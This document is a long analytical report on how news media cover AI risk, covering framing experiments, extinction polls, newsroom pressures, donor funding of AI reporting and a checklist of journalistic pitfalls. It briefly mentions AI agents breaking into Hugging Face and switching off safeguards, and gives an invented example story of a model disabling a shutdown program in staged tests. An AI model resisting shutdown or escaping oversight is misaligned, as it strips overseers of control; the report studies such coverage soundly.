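Another 97 participants read three unedited articles about catastrophic risks, a packet the researchers call "Doomsday". One passage suggested that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, these readers took a less positive view of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The data on safety testing were about 37 times more likely if opinions had shifted than if they hadn't. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, measures the strength of the evidence for a change,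 not the size of the change.

It is unclear whether the packet made people more afraid of losing control of AI, which was the question closest to AI takeover. The statements on that subject differed before and after the reading, so any change in the answers could be partly due to that difference. Hou and colleagues had no control group and compared these readers only with their own earlier answers. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers expected and answered accordingly.

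The results suggest that what an article reports matters more than whether its verbs make a machine sound human. Careless wording is still a problem, because a sentence saying that a chatbot "wanted" to be alive can be misleading even if it doesn't change readers' opinions of AI.

### What a single sitting leaves out

In all four studies, people read one text or a small packet and answered questions in the same session. The effects measured might disappear by the next day, or grow with repeated exposure. Outside an experiment, readers also see rival messages, and may hear a colleague dismiss a warning they read that morning.

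A less obvious problem is that by 2024 most participants, including those in the control group, had probably already come across warnings that AI might be dangerous. The experiments therefore measure the effect of one more article. If earlier articles had already caused most of the change in readers' views, another would seem harmless.

None of the four studies compared the same article with and without a reference to *The Terminator* or a photograph of a robot, so they provide little evidence about the practice that critics of science fiction in the news complain about most.

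Campaigners have also tested messages about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for organisations that want stronger AI governance, concluded that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern, and that messages about extinction had not produced lasting public action. Engagious (2026), a consultancy, told people they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had issued warnings. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. People supported the six policies presented to them whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

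Tests like these show which messages persuade people, not which ones inform them. But the Engagious result is relevant to news coverage like that of 2023, because a story whose main evidence is that a famous executive is worried may not persuade readers who distrust famous executives. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies in September 2026.

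### News habits and film habits

Surveys can cover what experiments miss, because researchers ask people about the news they actually follow. Their weakness is that people choose that news themselves. If a survey shows that regular readers of AI stories are more afraid of AI, the stories may have frightened them, or frightened people may look for more stories. Software engineers who fear for their jobs might both read more and worry more, even if reading had no effect.

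The findings are mixed. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, describes a 2024 American survey in which people who followed AI news reported both more trust and more fear. That is plausible, since regular readers learn about tumour detection as well as fraud. In another survey from the same year, most people had heard of AI but few said they understood how it works, and those who felt better informed were more positive. But people who like a technology also tend to read about it, so this doesn't show that learning about AI calms people.

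There is less evidence about science-fiction viewing. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study, reports that many experts thought films and novels had polarised the public and distracted it from what AI can currently do. The experts may be right, but they were giving their impressions, and the study did not measure the public's beliefs. A survey of film habits would have the same problem as a survey of news habits, because people who enjoy films about killer machines may already have found the idea gripping before they watched any.

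### Why the polls seem to disagree

Poll results about AI and extinction vary so much that a journalist could find support for almost any headline. The three polls in the table span less than a year.

| Pollster and date | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, October 2025 | How likely it was that AI would destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Whether "a technology will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 41% somewhat or very concerned |
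| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Whether "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% somewhat or very concerned |

The October figure comes from SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), and the March figure from YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and privacy*. The questions differed too much for the three figures to show a trend, though on a graph fear would appear to fall by 12 points in five months and then rise by 32. "Will cause the end" is a much stronger statement than "could potentially threaten", and the March question didn't mention AI. "Concerned" is also ambiguous, since a person may be concerned because extinction seems likely, or because it would be terrible even if it seems very unlikely.

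YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked Britons on 10 September 2026 whether AI "ending all human life is a realistic or unrealistic prospect". Offering only two answers is a problem because someone who put the chance at 5%, the median in the survey of AI researchers, could reasonably pick either.

Some outlets then exaggerated the results. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported on a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity, which is not the same as being terrified. The Express Tribune's headline, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), was more accurate. The word "now" in Landymore's headline was also doubtful, since a majority had called the destruction of humanity likely the previous October, well before Jacob Coxon resigned.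 In that October poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots also found them at least somewhat helpful, which means many people must have held both views.

### Before and after September 2026

Measuring whether the September coverage changed opinion requires the same pollster to ask the same question before and after it. Such series are rare for AI, according to Our World in Data, but Quinnipiac has one that asks Americans whether AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported in March that 55% said more harm, up 11 points from April 2025. On 30 September, three weeks after Coxon's post, the figure was 53%.

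So opinion on this question had already shifted before the September warnings and did not shift again when they came. Opinion on AI and jobs had shifted too. Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) reports that over the same 11 months, the share of Quinnipiac's respondents who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, and the share who feared for their own jobs rose from 21% to 30%.

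The last two figures show that most people who expected AI to destroy jobs did not expect it to take theirs. Both beliefs can be correct, but a worry about other people's jobs is more likely to come from news and conversation than from a person's own workplace. Axios published Dario Amodei's forecast of a white-collar jobs crisis during those months. Earlier coverage may therefore have helped create the opinion people already held when the September coverage appeared, though the polls can't show whether it did.

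Power bills and data centres gave many people another reason to dislike AI, one that did not depend on science fiction. In March 2026, 65% of Quinnipiac's respondents opposed an AI data centre in their community, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). The most common reasons included electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%). Lichtenberg reports that opposition in two other polls had reached at least 71% by September, higher than for nuclear plants. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first quarter of the year.

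Many Britons were also afraid of AI before the September warnings. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in April, and 41% agreed with the statement "I am afraid of AI", while 24% thought AI was positive for humanity.

Opinion about extinction may have changed differently from opinion about daily life. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. We would expect this pattern from the Engagious tests if warnings from AI insiders persuade mainly liberals. But the rise could have happened at any point in the three years between the two measurements. Liberals may also have had other reasons, such as distrust of technology executives who had grown close to President Trump.

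Another poll does suggest a quick change. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews from 18 to 21 September, reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The coverage quite possibly made catastrophe seem more serious to many people without changing how they expected AI to affect their own daily lives.

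CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes public opinion ten days after Coxon's post. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and most wanted development to slow down but not stop. These results cover a single point in time, so they can't show on their own whether opinion had changed.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked randomly recruited panels of about 1,300 Americans the same core questions about AI in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Another round after September would show more clearly how opinions had changed. Even then, researchers would struggle to separate the effect of the coverage from the effect of the events it described. AI agents did break into Hugging Face that summer, and learning of it from any source, even a sober news report, might have made people more worried.

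These figures also don't show whether the public came to see AI as a more important issue, as agenda setting would predict. To find out, pollsters would have to ask people to rank AI against prices, crime or health care before and after the coverage.

### What people think a takeover would be

A person who tells a pollster that AI threatens human survival may be thinking of a rebellious machine, a terrorist with a chatbot or a war between countries with AI weapons. When Quinnipiac asked poll respondents in September which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The 73% who were concerned about human survival therefore can't all be counted as afraid of AI takeover, because many of them were more concerned about people misusing AI.

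The same answers are mildly encouraging, because they show that most people can tell misuse of AI from loss of control over it when given both options.

The fullest descriptions of a takeover come from Obozintsev's students. Some wrote only a few words about robots taking over the world, while others wrote that AI might become too advanced to control. One feared that an effort to shut the machines down might fail "because of the intelligence behind the creation". That answer involves no robots, hatred or moment of awakening, and it is close to the argument that AI safety researchers make. But these were American students writing in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, and adults in 2026 may not imagine the same things.

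It is harder to establish whether people separate consciousness from capability. The difference matters because a real system, unlike Skynet, could be dangerous without being aware of anything. Clearer Thinking surveyed people about 16 possible worries and found that they worried least about AI systems suffering. It suggests that many people find AI consciousness implausible. If so, they can evidently worry about AI without thinking that it feels anything. But this evidence is indirect, because some respondents may believe that AI could be conscious but not care whether it suffers.

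Hou and colleagues asked people whether they agreed that humans might become unable to turn off advanced AI. Agreement doesn't show why they think so. One person might picture a machine that fears death, and another a program that has copied itself to a thousand computers. A researcher could learn much more by asking whether a system with no feelings might still resist being switched off, and why.

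### Worry without a test of knowledge

The polls often measure worry about AI but rarely measure knowledge of it. One exception is Quinnipiac University (2026), which asks people "How much do you feel you know about AI". The share who answered a great deal or a good amount was 47% in April 2025 and 45% in March 2026, but the share who believed AI would do more harm than good rose by 11 points over the same period.

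People can feel informed about AI without being informed. Someone may feel quite knowledgeable after watching every *Terminator* film, or less sure than before after reading the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* mentions research from 2024 in which people with a poorer grasp of AI were more easily swayed by negative coverage. This fits the fear that alarming stories mislead the uninformed, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that people who know little about any subject take more from each new article, whether it is right or wrong.

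The experiments don't show whether coverage gives readers a more accurate idea of AI. Hou and colleagues tested whether participants understood the articles they read. Hoes and Gilardi measured what people thought AI could do, but nobody knows the correct probability of extinction, so readers' estimates of it can't be checked for accuracy.

Research has answered some narrower questions, and a good study could use those answers. Researchers could give two groups articles about the Hugging Face break-in that contain the same facts. One article would open with Skynet and a picture of a robot, and the other with an explanation of what the agents were trying to do. A third group would read about something else. A month later, the researchers could ask all three groups whether the agents had robot bodies, whether anyone had switched off safeguards, whether the agents needed to be conscious, and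 how worried the readers were. Without such a study, the claim that science fiction leaves non-experts with a false idea of AI takeover is reasonable but unproven.

Such a study would have to measure knowledge and worry separately. A clear explanation of how the agents got out might leave readers better informed and more frightened, and researchers who measured only fear would wrongly conclude that the article was bad.

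## Why newsrooms produce the coverage they do

To learn why AI news stories look as they do, researchers have to ask the people who write, edit and pay for them. Journalists mostly describe the ordinary pressures of the job, while critics have focused more on who funds the work.

### Time, knowledge and access

Tarbell, a nonprofit that funds reporting on AI, estimates that only a few dozen journalists cover the subject full time. They often tell Tarbell that they lack the time and resources to report everything they want to, especially investigations. Tarbell has a reason to stress this shortage, because it raises money to address it.

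*AI literacy & communication* (2025), a review by CNTI, a research centre on news and technology, draws on two dozen studies of AI coverage. Several researchers found that journalists may lack the technical knowledge to check what they are told, rely too heavily on sources with a financial interest, and then adopt those sources' view of the story. A reporter who can't interpret a test log has to ask someone who can, and the easiest person to find often works for the company that ran the test. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI held most records of what the agents had written, so for five weeks reporters depended largely on its account of the motive, which METR later corrected.

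Interviews also matter because a press release gives every newsroom the same quotes. In *Disseminating Research News in HCI* (2020), a study of how research on people and computers becomes news, participants described interviews lasting from five minutes to more than an hour. The interviews often shaped the story more than the original paper did. One participant described talking for up to 45 minutes and getting "a one sentence summary of all that". Some researchers said that reporters arrived with the story already decided and pushed for quotes to fit it. These accounts rely on researchers' memories of their own coverage, and people may remember a pushy reporter better than a careful one. The study also found that journalists were often not to blame when an article left out important scientific details.

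The AI researcher Abeba Birhane, quoted by Princeton CITP, says reporters tend to repeat whatever a model's producer has said and become "a PR machine". Data from Vicsek and colleagues partly support this, showing that articles were more favourable when they quoted only people with a stake in the product.

Reporters with less access to company executives sometimes find more independent sources. CNTI describes how journalists in Ghana covered the poor working conditions of people in Nairobi who screened disturbing posts for Meta's contractors. The journalists could not reach executives in Silicon Valley, so they relied on workers, labour campaigners and leaked messages.

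### Alarming stories and their readers

In Freethink, Weiss-Blatt gives three examples of frightening AI stories that drew many readers. Microsoft's chief technology officer called Kevin Roose's account of the Sydney chatbot one of the most-read stories in the history of The New York Times. Steve Rose of The Guardian wrote that an article on AI's worst-case scenarios had attracted five times as many readers as one on the best cases. An essay warning of "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website on the day it appeared.

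Weiss-Blatt picked these examples because they were successes, and nobody has listed the alarming articles that few people opened. Rose's comparison is the closest to a fair one, but the worst-case article also had a striking headline, which quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky saying that everyone on Earth could "fall over dead in the same second".

If Rose's figure is at all typical, it helps explain why critics and researchers disagree. Suppose a website publishes two hopeful AI stories for every alarming one, and each hopeful story gets 10,000 readers while each alarming one gets 50,000. A researcher who counts articles will find twice as many hopeful stories as alarming ones, but readers will open alarming stories two and a half times as often as hopeful ones. The researchers who counted articles generally had no readership figures.

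The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Weiss-Blatt quotes, argues that shallow or sensational technology stories are cheaper to produce and often attract more readers, while the best reporting tends to appear in specialist publications.

Reporters gave Weiss-Blatt other reasons for dark coverage. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, said congratulating a company doesn't hold anyone to account. Karen Hao, then at The Wall Street Journal, said the long-term worries stem from real present harms. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica thought people had seen so many films about AI taking over that they expected it to happen. Those people presumably include reporters and editors. Weiss-Blatt quotes only a few journalists, but several of them clearly thought AI warranted some alarm.

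### A few specialists, and events with dates

A few "AI alpha journalists" produced a disproportionate number of the articles in a sample studied by Nguyen and Hekman, whose finding Ryazanov and colleagues cite. One of them, Cade Metz, wrote close to 200 for Wired and The New York Times. Such a specialist can recognise an old claim in a new press release. But when so few people write so much, their habits and contacts strongly influence what everyone else reads.

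Newsrooms also favour events. Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 gave reporters a date, a person to write about and a sentence to quote. A gradual handover to machines offers none of these, because companies do not stop relying on human judgement on a particular day. It becomes news only when somebody publishes a paper about it or a monthly statistic changes.

Companies benefit from this rule because they choose when to launch products. This probably helps explain why so many of the British articles in the 2018 study Nielsen cites were tied to the industry. Campaigners can use the rule too, by publishing an open letter.

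CNTI distinguishes between stories about AI in general, which look to the future and treat the technology as inevitable, and stories about a particular system in use now. The second kind tends to be more measured. A launch or a resignation could lead to either kind, but a reporter with two hours can more easily collect opinions about the future than test a product.

### Publishers that sell to AI companies, and publishers that sue them

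Some news organisations sell their articles to the companies they report on. Axios has a deal with OpenAI, and its chief executive, Jim VandeHei, told Columbia Journalism Review in August 2026 that if the payment seems fair, "you say yes". Others have sued OpenAI. Fortune's *Digital news outlets file lawsuit against OpenAI* (2024) covers suits by The Intercept, Raw Story and AlterNet over the use of their articles to train ChatGPT. The New York Times, which published many of the articles researchers have counted, had sued OpenAI and Microsoft two months earlier.

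Publishers without a deal or a lawsuit may still have an interest. A founder of a newsletter about search traffic told Columbia Journalism Review in April 2026 that publishers increasingly saw Google as a competitor because it was repackaging their news.

A publisher that OpenAI pays might go easy on the company, while one that is suing it might enjoy reporting its failures. Neither has an obvious reason to prefer stories about human extinction.

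A financial interest of this kind isn't evidence that anyone changed a story. In 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI, a paying customer, had found warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. But one critical article can't show that the money never matters, because readers wouldn't know if an editor had dropped an investigation. A researcher could compare a publisher's coverage of OpenAI before and after a deal with coverage from the same months by publishers that had no deal.

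### Who pays for AI reporting

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays reporters to work at established news organisations. *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants* (Roush, 2026) describes a one-year fellowship with a ten-week course, a nine-month placement and a stipend of $60,000 to $110,000, depending on experience. Hosts have included Bloomberg, The Guardian and TIME. Tarbell also offers grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for individual reporting projects.

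Its largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that manages the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund each gave between $100,000 and $1 million. All three take the risk of extinction from AI seriously.

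In October 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of it, and that they considered the subpoenas a form of intimidation (*OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits*, 2025). One of the groups in the story was the Future of Life Institute, which helps fund Tarbell. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reports that OpenAI complained to NBC about who had paid the reporter, but not about the reporting itself. NBC then added a disclosure to the article.

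NBC should have included that disclosure from the start, because readers were entitled to know about the connection. But the subpoenas were real regardless of who paid the reporter's salary, and anyone who doubted the story could check them.

Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani there was a "strict firewall" between funding and journalism, and that Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments or angles. Coefficient Giving said it had no involvement in decisions about coverage. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and the parent company of The Verge said the fellows answered to the newsrooms' own editors. Tani thought the fellows had done useful work, some of it positive about AI and some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but that editors should hesitate to take in reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. Semafor, where Tani works, had briefly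 hosted a fellow itself.

Tarbell also publishes Transformer, a news site about AI. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) bars funders from choosing or reviewing stories, requires disclosure when an article covers a funder, and forbids staff to own shares in individual companies they cover. It also states the site's view that AI might soon reshape society and could pose large risks. Proof News, a nonprofit outlet with different donors, similarly keeps funders out of editorial decisions. Its supporters include the search company DuckDuckGo, a competitor of Google.

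A firewall stops a donor from editing a story, but the donor can still pay for more reporters on one subject, as a cancer charity might pay for more reporting on cancer. Donors can also affect who becomes a reporter and how new reporters are trained. Tarbell says it selects fellows for journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideology. However, Crosson had earlier co-founded a project that connected journalists with AI safety experts, according to Tarbell's fundraising page.

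The Washington Examiner reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. But its examples were mostly about present harms, including deepfakes, cheating, data centres' energy use and chatbots that could encourage self-harm. Critics say talk of extinction crowds out much the same subjects. The Examiner also didn't compare the fellows with other reporters. If their colleagues wrote about deepfakes just as often, the donors' money may not have affected the choice of subject.

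### Weiss-Blatt's larger claim

Besides criticising one fellowship, Weiss-Blatt wrote in Techdirt's *2023* that fear of extinction, backed by effective altruists, "took over" the AI industry, media coverage and regulation that year. Fortune (2025) reports her estimate that a small circle of donors had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, used her research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

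She has good evidence of who paid for what, but much less of how the money affected the news. The $1 billion estimate covers all spending on existential risk, including research that never involved a journalist. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that for a decade the donors mainly tried to persuade elite institutions. Tarbell had only seven fellows in its 2024 group, far too few to account for the many warnings the year before. Existential risk appeared in only about 3% of the AI articles that Allaham and colleagues collected from 2022 to 2024, which is hard to call a takeover of media coverage.

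Weiss-Blatt also cites Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and wrote in 2024 that its ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If he is right, those ideas could reach the news indirectly whenever a reporter quoted one of those leaders, without anyone paying a journalist. That would also support her request that reporters explain where a warning comes from.

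Campaigners have recently begun paying for access to large audiences. The Inquirer reports that the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a group that warns about extinction, received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator received 1.6 million. Unlike a fellowship, this is advertising, because the group is paying to spread a message it has already chosen. On the industry side, The Decoder reports that Leading the Future, a political fund backed by technology investors and AI companies, had raised more than $100 million to resist regulation.

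Weiss-Blatt also accuses the media of false balance. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), she objects that a documentary put the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li beside Yudkowsky, whom she introduces as the writer of Harry Potter fan fiction. It is fair to point out that Yudkowsky lacks conventional credentials, but researchers are divided about the likelihood of a takeover, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose credentials are as strong as anyone's in the field, share many of his worries.

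### Eighteen pitfalls

The best-known advice for reporters comes from two Princeton computer scientists, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*. The post that introduced it, *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, explains that they analysed more than 50 articles from The New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat. They sorted the pitfalls into four groups:

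| Group | Pitfalls | One of their examples |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing AI with people | Describing AI as acting on its own; using pictures of robots; likening AI to human intelligence; likening it to human skill | CNN used a robot picture for an article about finding patterns in financial data |
| Exaggeration | Hyperbole; comparisons with historic revolutions; unsupported predictions; false claims about a product; misreported studies; grand words for ordinary actions | The New York Times reported that a grading program "teaches itself how to score", when it only compared answers with an answer key |
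| Interested sources | Treating company staff as neutral; repeating publicity phrases | The Financial Times described exam software almost entirely from the seller's point of view |
| Missing limitations | Leaving them out; burying them; attributing them to "skeptics"; hiding human labour; giving accuracy figures without explanation; calling AI an inscrutable black box | Bloomberg reported 90% accuracy for a crime-prediction program without explaining the figure |

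The grading program belonged to a company called Bakpax, which shut down in May 2022. Kapoor and Narayanan found 19 problems in the Times's article about it.

The checklist was designed mainly to catch hype, and parts of it are now dated. One prediction it called "unjustified" was the Times's statement that chatbots would "eventually become truly conversational". The Times had given no evidence for it, but ChatGPT came out two months after the checklist. The warning against describing AI as acting without human supervision has also been harder to follow since July 2026, when hundreds of agents acted unsupervised.

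The Associated Press, whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow, has updated its advice on AI as the technology has changed. *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook* (Meir) announced the first guidance, which told journalists not to give AI systems human characteristics or call them "he" or "she". *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) reports that the new edition defines AI agents as systems designed to act autonomously for a person or institution, and advises reporters to explain what the agent is for.

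Garance Burke, an AP reporter, told the Reuters Institute that journalists should find out whether a system works, where people use it, who makes money from it and whom it may harm. CNTI recommends quoting affected workers and independent technical experts, and giving priority to specific, current uses. The last recommendation would improve much of the coverage, but a newsroom that followed it strictly would hardly cover takeover, which lies in the future. Reporters can still cover the subject by writing about tests and incidents that have already happened.

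### One story, written twice

Here is an invented story that makes several of these mistakes:

> **Rogue AI fights for its life as scientists race to pull the plug**
>
> A terrifying new AI has refused to die. In scenes straight out of *The Terminator*, the machine realised its creators were about to kill it and sabotaged the off switch, proving that the experts who warn of human extinction were right all along.

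A reporter who had asked the right questions might have written this instead:

> **AI model blocked shutdown in 12 of 100 staged tests, its developer says**
>
> An AI model disabled a shutdown program in 12 of 100 laboratory tests and carried on with a list of maths problems, the software company Norwell reported on Tuesday. Norwell's researchers had told the model to complete every problem but had not told it to allow a shutdown. When they added that instruction, the model obeyed it in all 100 further tests. Joan Pruitt, who ran the tests, puts the chance that people lose control of AI within 20 years at about 5%, which she calls a personal guess. Derek Lal, a computer scientist with no ties to Norwell, thinks the chance is far lower and says the tests show only that the instruction was badly worded. Nobody outside Norwell has repeated the tests.

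The new version reports what the model did and leaves open why. The first version claimed that the machine was afraid to die, which no shutdown test could show. The new version also separates Pruitt's personal estimate of 5% from the measured 12%. If Pruitt had declined to give a number, the reporter should have written that she offered no estimate.

The rewritten headline is still striking, and it should be, because the model disabled the shutdown program without anyone telling it to. "Software test produces unexpected results" would also mislead readers. But the new opening is nearly three times as long, and an editor who watches readership figures might still prefer the original.

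### Whether the advice works

No published study appears to show that such guidance improves coverage. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) calls it "essential" that journalists adopt such methods, but doesn't test them. *Reporting Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook for teaching journalists, reprints all eighteen pitfalls, which shows only that teachers find them useful. CNTI found that existing research doesn't clearly assess the quality of AI coverage, and it lists what counts as "high-quality" reporting among the open research questions.

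Advice about human-like wording may matter less to readers than its supporters expect, since Hou and colleagues found that such wording had little or no effect on people's opinions of AI.

Researchers could test the checklist by giving it to a randomly chosen half of a group of reporters. Coders who didn't know which reporters had received it would then count the mistakes in each reporter's next ten AI stories. They would also have to record which important events each reporter missed, because a reporter could avoid all eighteen pitfalls by not covering an event, such as the Hugging Face break-in, at all.
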